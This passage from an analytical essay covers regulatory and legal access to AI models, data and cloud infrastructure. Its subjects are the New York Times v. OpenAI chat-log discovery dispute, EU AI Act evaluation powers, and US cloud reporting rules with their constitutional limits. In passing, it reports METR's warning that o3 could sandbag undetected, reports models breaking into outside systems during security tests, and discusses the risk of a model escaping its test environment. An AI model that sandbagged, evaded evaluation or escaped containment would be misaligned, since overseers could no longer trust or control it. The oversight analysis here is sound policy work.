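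Bias in the sample is a more serious problem than its size. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's order and had to replace more than a million, or 5 per cent, of those chosen for the sample. It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Those figures add up to roughly 1.7 million, although the motion elsewhere gives more than two million. Replacement does little harm if the lost chats resembled the rest. But if the deleted 5 per cent had contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have held 45 per cent more of them than the sample with replacements, since 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45.

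The *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) described two anonymised samples of 5 million rows each, and keyword searches to test whether deleted chats differ from retained ones. OpenAI searched some of its recent logs for such a test, but the result is redacted in the publishers' motion.

### Nineteen billion redactions

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to run keyword searches and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works, instead of all 20 million. Wang refused in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing the users' identities. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she noted that it had already spent time and money on removing identities from all 20 million chats. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never meant to hand them over, and that neither "bode well for OpenAI."

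OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions applied by an AI tool. At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand for each of the 15.4 million logs. She called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say this version still hid some of their own names and web domains. Software that hides every name and web address to protect users also hides newspapers' names and addresses, which the publishers most need to search for.

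OpenAI called its redactions "intentionally robust". The publishers see them as obstruction, but a company might also redact heavily if it feared releasing a user's medical history, and OpenAI's motive is unclear from the public record. If both sides had checked the tool's redactions on a few thousand chats before it ran on the rest, they would probably have found the problem months earlier.

### Users who are not parties

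The people whose chats the publishers received were not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI argued that these users confide health worries, household finances and business secrets to ChatGPT, and that it had promised to let them delete their chats. The May 2025 order overrode that promise for ordinary ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI told users that the order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose contracts prevent it from storing their data. As with Microsoft's exemptions from abuse monitoring, large institutions kept more control than individuals did.

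Storing chats exposes them less than giving them to the opposing side. OpenAI said it stored the chats covered by the order separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them. The opposing side received the 20 million chats with identities removed, under access controls that OpenAI designed to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

OpenAI (2025) told Stein in November that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was unrelated to the publishers' claims, and that the publishers conceded this. By that figure, its keyword search would have exposed fewer than 2,000 conversations. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Wang replied that unrelated chats matter to fair use because they can show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles.

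Stein upheld her ruling in January 2026. As Lee explains, Stein found three protections sufficient: the number of chats was cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identities were removed, and existing limits restricted who could read the evidence. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps. That reasoning fits retained chats better than deleted ones, because users had relied on OpenAI's promise when they deleted them.

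The keyword search would clearly have been better for users, but OpenAI would have chosen and run it, and the publishers already doubted what OpenAI said about searching. A trusted third party could have run the publishers' searches and released only the matches. This would have answered the question of copying with much less harm to privacy. It would not have answered the question of competition, but a small random sample of unrelated chats might have been enough for that.

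OpenAI spoke for the users, who had no separate representation. Its own interest in withholding the logs made even its good arguments easy to discount.

### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it made false statements about what it could search, deleted billions of chats, including some after Wang's order, and spoiled the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduces their articles substantially and systematically. They also want OpenAI to pay their legal and expert fees, including the cost of cross-country trips to the room. The Times has spent more than $28 million on AI litigation, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

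OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion in August, denying that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*), and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. By early November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). No ruling on the sanctions motion has been reported.

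The inspectors had little means of confirming whether OpenAI was telling the truth. They used its machines, needed its approval for software and relied on its descriptions of the data. To test a statement about what OpenAI could search, they had to question an employee under oath, and they didn't get proper answers until April 2026. Courts and some regulators with a legal right of access, such as the European Commission, can compel such testimony and punish false answers, but a private auditor who depends on the company's cooperation cannot.

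### Taking the data out of the owner's hands

One remedy is to give the inspectors a copy. A group of authors suing OpenAI in California first inspected its training data in a similar locked room. According to Futurism, the company had never before let outsiders view that data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* (2025) describes how the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset. OpenAI had objected that the copy would sit on a less secure system, and the judge told the parties to file a security plan under seal. With their own copy, inspectors can use any software they like, and nobody can erase their results by changing a setting. But the copy gives thieves a second place to attack, and inspectors still can't tell whether it is complete.

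A cloud provider could help check whether the data is complete, because it holds records that the data's owner did not write. Storage logs, for example, might show when files disappeared and how large they were, without revealing any conversations. Commitments would help too. If OpenAI had given the court a hash of each chat when the publishers chose their sample, the publishers could later have checked which chats OpenAI had replaced. Hashes could not have restored the deleted chats or helped anyone recognise the 78 million chats that OpenAI says were already on the machine.

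## The European Commission's right of access to models, code and infrastructure

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to demand access to an AI model, its source code and the machines it runs on, without a lawsuit. The power covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Act calls this company the model's "provider", but "developer" is clearer because the company often rents its machines from a compute provider.

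Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles enforcement. Its powers come from *Article 91*, on requests for information, and *Article 92*, on evaluations of models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission published a draft on 12 March and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Comparing the two versions is the easiest way to see which objections the Commission accepted.

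### From a question to an access decision

A full procedure runs as follows:

1. The AI Office may invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" before it asks for anything formally.
2. The Commission sends a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the technical documentation that the Act already obliges developers to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request states its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers.
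3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.
4. The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.
5. The Commission adopts a decision that requests access. It gives the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. It must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and it may set minimum speeds for the connection.
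6. Commission staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, examine the model.

The Commission can skip the request for information when it is investigating systemic risk, the danger that a highly capable model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 outside experts is most likely to trigger such an investigation. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked the Commission to state that access to a model is always a last resort. Article 92 supports that reading for investigations of whether a developer complies with the Act, but not for investigations of systemic risk.

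BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the structured dialogue to be compulsory before any access decision. The final text leaves it optional.

### Kinds of access

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft listed what those means could be, and the final list is almost the same. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft list.

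| Kind of access | What it would let an evaluator do | Change since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model inputs and read its outputs | None |
| Internal access | Probably use tools and versions that the public cannot; the regulation does not define it | None |
| Source code | Read the software that runs or trains the model | None |
| Weights | Run, probe or retrain the model independently | None |
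| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the machines that run the model | None |
| System state | Inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working | Clearer wording |
| Employees' access | Use whatever the developer's own staff can use | Access is now expressly "not limited to" this |

Industry groups asked the Commission to remove several of these items, and it removed none. But it added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had complained that nothing in the draft tied the extent of access to its purpose. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had proposed the stricter wording "necessary and proportionate", which would have made it easier for a developer to argue that a less intrusive method was enough. Developers may still be able to argue this, because another article of the Act, as CCIA Europe points out, limits the AI Office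 to requesting data that is "strictly necessary".

Access to the weights caused the sharpest disagreement, because anyone who copies them has the whole model and can retrain it for other uses. BSA cites a list of 38 ways to attack weights, compiled by the research organisation RAND. It argues that if the EU demanded weights, governments elsewhere would do the same, including some with much weaker legal protections. It says a regulator can learn enough through a controlled interface, joint tests or secure machines kept in the developer's custody. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lets developers offer outside evaluators such arrangements.

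Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that access through an interface is not enough. The feedback, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, cites a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

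These positions are closer than they look, because the regulation gives the Commission access to weights but does not require that it receive a copy. A Commission decision could therefore let evaluators run their tests on the developer's secure machines. That would meet most of BSA's concern, though the Commission is not obliged to choose this arrangement.

Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions of a model from before the developer added its safeguards, because these show what the model can do. The final text doesn't mention such versions, but it entitles the Commission to "all the elements" of the model that an evaluation needs, which may include them.

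### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs that could record what the evaluators do. Uuk supports this, since a developer that can watch the tests could adapt the model to pass them. CCIA Europe replies that logs are a basic security measure, and that the Act itself requires strong cybersecurity for the most capable models. BSA adds that without logs a developer can't check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose.

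The draft allowed the Commission to order developers to "disable and remove" logging. The final text keeps only "disable", and only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. BSA suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol instead. If a neutral party kept the logs sealed until the evaluation ended, the developer could not watch the tests but would still have a record of them. The regulation seems to allow this.

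### Training data and hyperparameters

Regulation 2026/1755 names neither training data nor hyperparameters, so a request for information is the Commission's more reliable way to learn about them. Under Annex XI of the Act, developers must document their training methods and main design choices, and the type, origin and amount of their data. If the documentation does not give the batch size or learning rate, the Commission can ask for them as additional information, provided it needs them to judge compliance. It is less clear whether "information" could include the dataset itself.

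An access decision might also reach hyperparameters and training data. Training scripts are source code, and they often contain the hyperparameters or point to the file that does. Employees' access could include the storage that holds the data. But Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that its training data is not part of the model. It could add that Article 74, which deals with high-risk systems, explicitly lists "training, validation and testing data sets", so legislators would have named data in Article 92 if they had meant to include it. No court has yet decided the question.

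The difference would matter if, for example, an inspector wanted to know whether a model learned mainly from protein sequences, which can be determined only with the code, data and hyperparameters together. With all three, the Commission could test the accuracy of the developer's account. It would still have no direct way to find a second training run the developer had not disclosed, although the fine for incomplete answers gives the developer a reason to disclose it.

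### When the model runs on another company's cloud

In the consultation, BSA pointed out that developers often offer their models through other companies' clouds, and one model may run on several at once. A developer may have neither the contractual nor the legal authority to give the Commission access to those companies' machines. BSA asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to machines that the developer owns or controls. It wanted a separate procedure for approaching the host directly when an evaluation requires a third party's machines.

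The Commission did neither. The final text still lists "the infrastructure used for hosting", without specifying whose, and Articles 91 and 92 place duties only on the developer or its representative. A compute provider that only hosts a model therefore has no duty to cooperate under these provisions.

This would matter little in many evaluations, because the developer controls its code, its weights and the software on its rented servers, and can create accounts there for the evaluators without any action by the compute provider. But the developer needs the provider's consent to give them access to the hypervisor, the building or the provider's records about its customers, and the contract between the two companies may not guarantee that consent.

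If the compute provider refuses access, the developer may be held responsible. The regulation requires developers to ensure that access comes without "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It has no exception for obstacles that a third party creates, though a developer that had done all it could would have a reasonable defence against a fine. Large developers would be wise to put an inspection clause into their cloud contracts.

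The compute provider's billing and network records, which the developer can't hand over, could provide independent evidence. They would help evaluators who might want to confirm that the model they test is the same one that answers the public, or that the developer has declared all its large training runs. The Commission can ask the compute provider for these records, but Articles 91 and 92 do not oblige the provider to answer. The rule on logging also covers only the developer's logs, so the compute provider's own logs would keep running during an evaluation.

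A cloud host that also develops a model must give access as its developer, as Google must for the Gemini models it runs on its own cloud. The Act also treats a company as the provider if it commissions a model from others and sells it under its own name.

Open-weight models create the opposite difficulty. Anyone can download them, and BSA notes that such a model may run in thousands of places while its original developer hosts none of them. But evaluators can also download the weights, so they need the developer's machines less. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, an open licence does not by itself release a developer from its duties, and the documentation exemptions for some open models do not cover models with systemic risk.

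The AI Office has stronger powers over finished AI systems than over the models inside them when one company builds both, as with ChatGPT. Under a provision added in July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal offices. They can also order the company to retain data. Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't include that power, and the publishers suing OpenAI had to get a retention order from a judge.

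Even these powers may not cover an independent compute provider. They apply to "operators", which include developers, importers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems professionally, but do not obviously include a company that only rents out servers. The premises must also be in the EU, which excludes data centres elsewhere.

### High-risk systems under Article 74

A separate rule, *Article 74*, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. National authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only if they need it to check the system against the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documentation have not settled the matter. Authorities will have little to check for some time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports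 that amendments in July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for the listed sensitive uses and 12 months for products already under EU safety law, such as toys. The requirements therefore start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Who the experts are

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It normally publishes a call for applicants and may keep a standing list to choose from, but it may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Because the panel's job includes warning the AI Office about risky models, CCIA Europe objected that a member who had raised an alarm about a model might not evaluate it impartially, but the Commission kept the rule.

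Before appointing an expert, the Commission checks whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk considered a similar test in the draft too weak. Experts at the European Medicines Agency may not have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the EU's food safety agency requires experts to declare their interests from the previous five. He also noted that the test overlooked research grants and free computing time, which AI companies commonly use to support outside researchers.

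Because few people outside the companies know how to evaluate the largest models, Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. The final text requires each expert to submit a declaration of interest and lets the Commission end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt. But it does not stop experts from taking a job with a developer soon afterwards, which Uuk had wanted to bar for 12 months.

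Companies gained some ground too:

- Developers can submit "reasoned observations" about an expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a high bar.
- The Commission must assess an expert's security measures, whereas under the draft it only had to take them into account. The expert must then maintain them throughout the appointment.
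- The Act's own rule on protecting sensitive data, which requires effective cybersecurity, now applies to the experts as well.
- CCIA Europe feared that one expert might examine several competitors and leak secrets between them. The Commission must now consider an expert's earlier evaluations for it, but these do not disqualify the expert.

### Who else can read the file

If an evaluation leads towards a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer can ask to see the evidence. That evidence may contain other companies' secrets, for instance if the Commission collected documents from a competitor or from a customer that complained.

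The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance may read the whole file unredacted, and the Commission can require them to do so on its premises. They must report any job they take with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. The New York court in the OpenAI case relied on a similar division between outside lawyers and company staff.

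CCIA Europe thought these safeguards much too weak for source code and also criticised the time allowed for objections. The final text still gives a company one week to object when the Commission believes it may disclose something the company calls confidential. If the company objects, the Commission must give reasons for any decision to disclose and wait at least another week before doing so.

The public learns much less. Uuk asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, but the regulation does not require any.

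### Fines and interim measures

The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, even if its model complies with the rules. The fine can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The draft allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or two months in complex cases. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing, as in competition cases, but the final text does not include one.

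The Commission can order interim measures before any of this, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows such orders against AI systems but not against general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add new powers. Uuk strongly supported the provision, because a faulty model can quickly harm everyone who builds on it. The Commission kept the provision, so a developer that receives such an order may well challenge the order on CCIA Europe's grounds.

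### First uses

The Commission has used the first of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, so his date is probably more reliable than the 29 August given in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

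According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two groups of requests. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content to provide them, along with details of how they comply with copyright law. In its first formal questions about training data, the Commission therefore requested written descriptions of the data. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, so the two reports disagree about who was asked what. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies.

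Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91 states that the developer of a model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Article 75a lets companies ignore simple requests about AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such distinction for models.

The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient. The legal basis is uncertain, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

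The Commission does not seem to have adopted an access decision under Article 92. Mondaq describes evaluations as still to come, and Mätzler, writing on 2 December, calls the requests the AI Office's first formal ones and mentions no access decision. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments for evaluators, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

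## The proposed US cloud reporting rule and its constitutional limits

The EU's rules on general-purpose models place duties on the developer and almost none on a company that only rents out machines. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would instead require American compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. The department's test for which models to report could have pushed providers to look at their customers' files. Lu's 2025 article, which also compares the big providers' contracts, uses the proposal to work out how far the Constitution would let such a law go.

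### What providers would have had to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed the rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to carry out two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. Joe Biden's broad order on AI, Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, directed the department to require a report whenever a foreign person used an American cloud to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

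Under the first order, providers would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who substantially controlled a customer company or owned at least a quarter of it. The bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought they would be too burdensome to check. It could also restrict or ban accounts from a country or person with a record of abuse. In an earlier round of comments, some respondents had warned that skilled hackers would get past identity checks.

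The second order added the training report, which had to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have reported through the American provider. The bureau exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a subsidiary that rented out its own machines abroad apparently would not have had to report.

### How a capability test leads to the files

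Providers could collect all of this without opening any files, but they would first have to decide which training runs to report. The proposal covered models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as finding software vulnerabilities, overloading websites or spreading disinformation. A model also had to be a "dual-use foundation model" or have other technical features of concern.

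AGORA's copy of the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (AGORA is an online collection of AI laws) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify to do so.

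To apply these criteria to a running job, a provider would need the data to judge its breadth, the code to identify the training method, and the hyperparameters to count the parameters. Even with all three, it could only guess how well the finished model would perform dangerous tasks.

The bureau also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Read literally, this covers a customer's job that uses a few dozen chips to adapt a large open-weight model for hacking, even though compute accounting would never identify it.

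Lu concludes that complying could involve a customer's data as well as its computing use. That is a fair reading of the capability wording, though the department had kept the option of avoiding the problem by publishing technical conditions that would cover any model meeting them. Biden's order had already set a temporary condition of this kind, based on 10²⁶ operations in a large cluster within one data centre, which a provider can estimate from its own records. But such a number is a poor guide to whether a model can write malware. Lu describes this as a trade-off between what regulators can easily measure and what tracks the danger.

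### Revocation and the 2026 rule on remote access

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A presidential notice of March 2025 on govinfo records the revocation but lists Trump's 2021 order without marking it as revoked. The customer checks therefore still have a basis in an executive order, but the training reports do not. AGORA's copy of the proposed rule, also from March 2025, marks it as not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed.

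Newer American measures concern who rents AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but apparently could rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

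A TechCrunch estimate, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 34 per cent of top speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assumed, these chips would need more than twelve years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the rule planned under Biden's order.

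A data centre can apply most of the rule using ownership records and billing data. But an exporter needs no licence if the computing power serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the customer must use the system exclusively for recommendations, and that the exception excludes anything that generates new content. Current telemetry classifiers can tell inference from training, but not a recommender from a chatbot, so the bureau will have to rely on the exporter's report, which depends on what the data centre and its customer tell the exporter.

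WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has the legal power to impose all of this. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change that. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. But the bureau maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

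According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of Congress introduced a different bill in June, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

### When a provider searches for the government

Lu's constitutional argument centers on the difference between voluntary and compulsory reporting. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches only by the government and those who act for it. A cloud company that reads a customer's files for its own reasons therefore doesn't violate the amendment, though it may breach a contract.

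Lu therefore first asks when a provider becomes the government's agent. The Supreme Court has given no clear test, and the regional appeals courts use different ones. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government. Another, the Sixth Circuit, treats a private party as the government's agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated.

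The closest comparison is *United States v. Miller* (6th Cir. 2020). Federal law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse images they discover. Google looked for such images by comparing hashes of users' files with hashes of known images. A defendant argued that Google had searched his files on the government's behalf. The court disagreed, because the law required Google to report the images it found but not to search for them.

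The 2024 proposal would likewise have required a report only when a provider knew of a relevant training run, and Lu accepts that it would not have made providers government agents. A law ordering them to scan customers' training data probably would make them government agents under the Sixth Circuit's compulsion test, and the search would then need a warrant or a recognised exception.

The bureau's definition of "knowledge" makes the proposal a harder case than Lu suggests. It included awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer from a company's "willful avoidance of facts". If a foreign security company ran 20,000 chips for two months in a steady pattern typical of training, its provider would know that a large model was probably in training, but not what the model could do. If officials treated the provider's refusal to open the files as wilful avoidance,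 the duty to report would in practice require providers to search customers' files. A provider that had always promised customers not to look would have a good answer to that charge, but no court has considered the question.

Providers can also defend a search by showing that they had their own reason for it. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted little more than Facebook's statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for scanning. Microsoft enforced its terms for its own reasons when it reviewed its Israeli military accounts in 2025, though it did not open their content. But Lu finds no public sign that the large providers examine the contents of training runs. If they started only after Congress passed a law, they would struggle to argue that the practice was private.

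After a company reports what it found in a private search, the government may repeat that search but may not go beyond it. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit allowed police to open files that no Google employee had viewed, because it found the hash matching reliable enough. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have ruled the other way in similar cases.

A hash match identifies a known file almost with certainty, but most flags for training runs can be false when such runs are rare. An official who opened the data after such a flag would learn nearly all of its contents for the first time, so even the Sixth Circuit would probably require a warrant.

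### Whether encryption makes files private

If the provider is the government's agent, the next question is whether it has carried out a search. In American law, a search usually means a violation of a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The customer must actually expect privacy, and the expectation must be reasonable. Lu thinks customers who encrypt their files easily meet the first condition. Courts have not decided whether the second holds for encrypted files in a cloud.

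Her main argument is an analogy with locked containers, which the Fourth Amendment protects. A federal court in Texas likened encrypted files to opaque containers in 2009. A New York court gave weight to the password and encryption on a laptop in 2014, but upheld the search on other grounds.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, rejected the analogy between encryption and a lock in 2001. He compared encryption to writing in code or in a foreign language. The Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from translating a letter they lawfully hold, so he saw no reason why it should stop them from deciphering one. His critics reply that encryption does exclude people as a lock does, because a reader can learn a language or guess a simple code but cannot guess a modern key.

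Lu adds that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data since Kerr wrote. In *Riley v. California* (2014) it required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it extended protection to phone location records. Both cases concerned individuals' private lives. A company's training data may contain no such information, though Lu replies that it often includes health or financial records.

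Kerr's objection seems less damaging to cloud customers than it first appears, because it concerns an official who already has the encrypted text and deciphers it. A monitoring law would more likely require the provider to obtain a key or capture the data in readable form, which is closer to entering a locked room. Customers may not need the encryption argument. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit protected emails stored with an internet provider because people reasonably trust such a company with their messages.

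Lu leaves out two doctrines that could help the government more. The first concerns foreigners, the only customers the 2024 proposal targeted. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. The case did not settle how far the amendment protects a foreign company's files on a server in Virginia. If it does not protect them, the strongest claims against content inspection would belong to American customers, whom the proposal did not cover.

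The other doctrine allows officials to inspect a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, without a warrant. Congress might try to add cloud computing to this group, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court refused to include hotels. It held that a hotel must be able to contest a police demand for its guest register before facing a penalty. Cloud companies, which also keep records about their customers, look more like hotels than gun dealers.

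### Records, contents and consent

People can lose a reasonable expectation of privacy in information they share with a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no protected privacy in the numbers they dial, because the phone company receives those numbers and records them for its own business. Lower courts have said the same of internet addresses. Lu expects this principle to cover billing records and logs of computing use but not encrypted contents. This is probably the strongest part of her analysis, and it means the government could collect most usage metadata without a warrant.

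The line between records and contents is less clear for detailed measurements, because fine enough readings from a chip can reveal what it is processing. A law that required providers to record power draw in such detail would collect something close to content. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to measure the heat coming from a house. But that decision rested largely on the special status of the home, and a provider that measures its own power cables intrudes on nobody's property. No court has yet heard such a case about a data centre.

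A customer may also give up its rights by agreeing to a provider's terms. Here the courts disagree:

| Case | Service | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Bohannon* (federal court, California, 2020) | Microsoft OneDrive | The user consented, because the terms let Microsoft access files to enforce them |
| *Pauli* (Minnesota appeals court) | Dropbox | The user lost his privacy rights when he broke the terms |
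| *Warshak* (Sixth Circuit, 2010) | Email provider | The provider's right of access did not remove the users' privacy |
| *Irving* (federal court, Kansas, 2018) | Facebook | The user kept his rights, because the terms did not explicitly remove them |
| *DiTomasso* (federal court, New York, 2014) | Two online services | A passing mention of the police was not enough, but a clear warning of active cooperation amounted to consent |

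The three largest cloud providers state that customers control their own data, and none warns that it will monitor content for the police. Lu infers that their terms may not amount to consent. Kerr goes further and argues that terms of service should have no bearing on consent. This position helps cloud customers, although his view of encryption does not.

This protection depends on current contracts, which a provider can rewrite. Under the approach in *DiTomasso*, an explicit warning that the provider inspects training data and passes its findings to officials might be enough to remove it. Courts sympathise with ordinary users who never read the terms, but they may be less sympathetic to a company that rents thousands of chips and has lawyers to review its contracts.

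### Decryption tools as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts apply a lenient test to required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and Lu expects that a duty to report names, payments and quantities of computing would pass it. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could assist cyberattacks is more doubtful, because the provider would have to give an opinion that experts might dispute. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a cancer warning as uncontroversial because it lacked strong scientific support.

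Lu's most ambitious claim is that the government could not make providers build tools to read encrypted data. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Customers can lock the provider out with their own encryption keys and confidential hardware, so a provider that had to inspect their data would first have to write software to defeat these protections.
2. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit extended First Amendment protection to the source code of encryption software.
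3. A provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy, so a law that made it write a backdoor would make it convey the opposite message.
4. Such a law must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security is compelling, but a backdoor into every customer's data would expose a great many people in order to find a few training runs. Wrongdoers could also evade it by splitting up their jobs or adding their own encryption.

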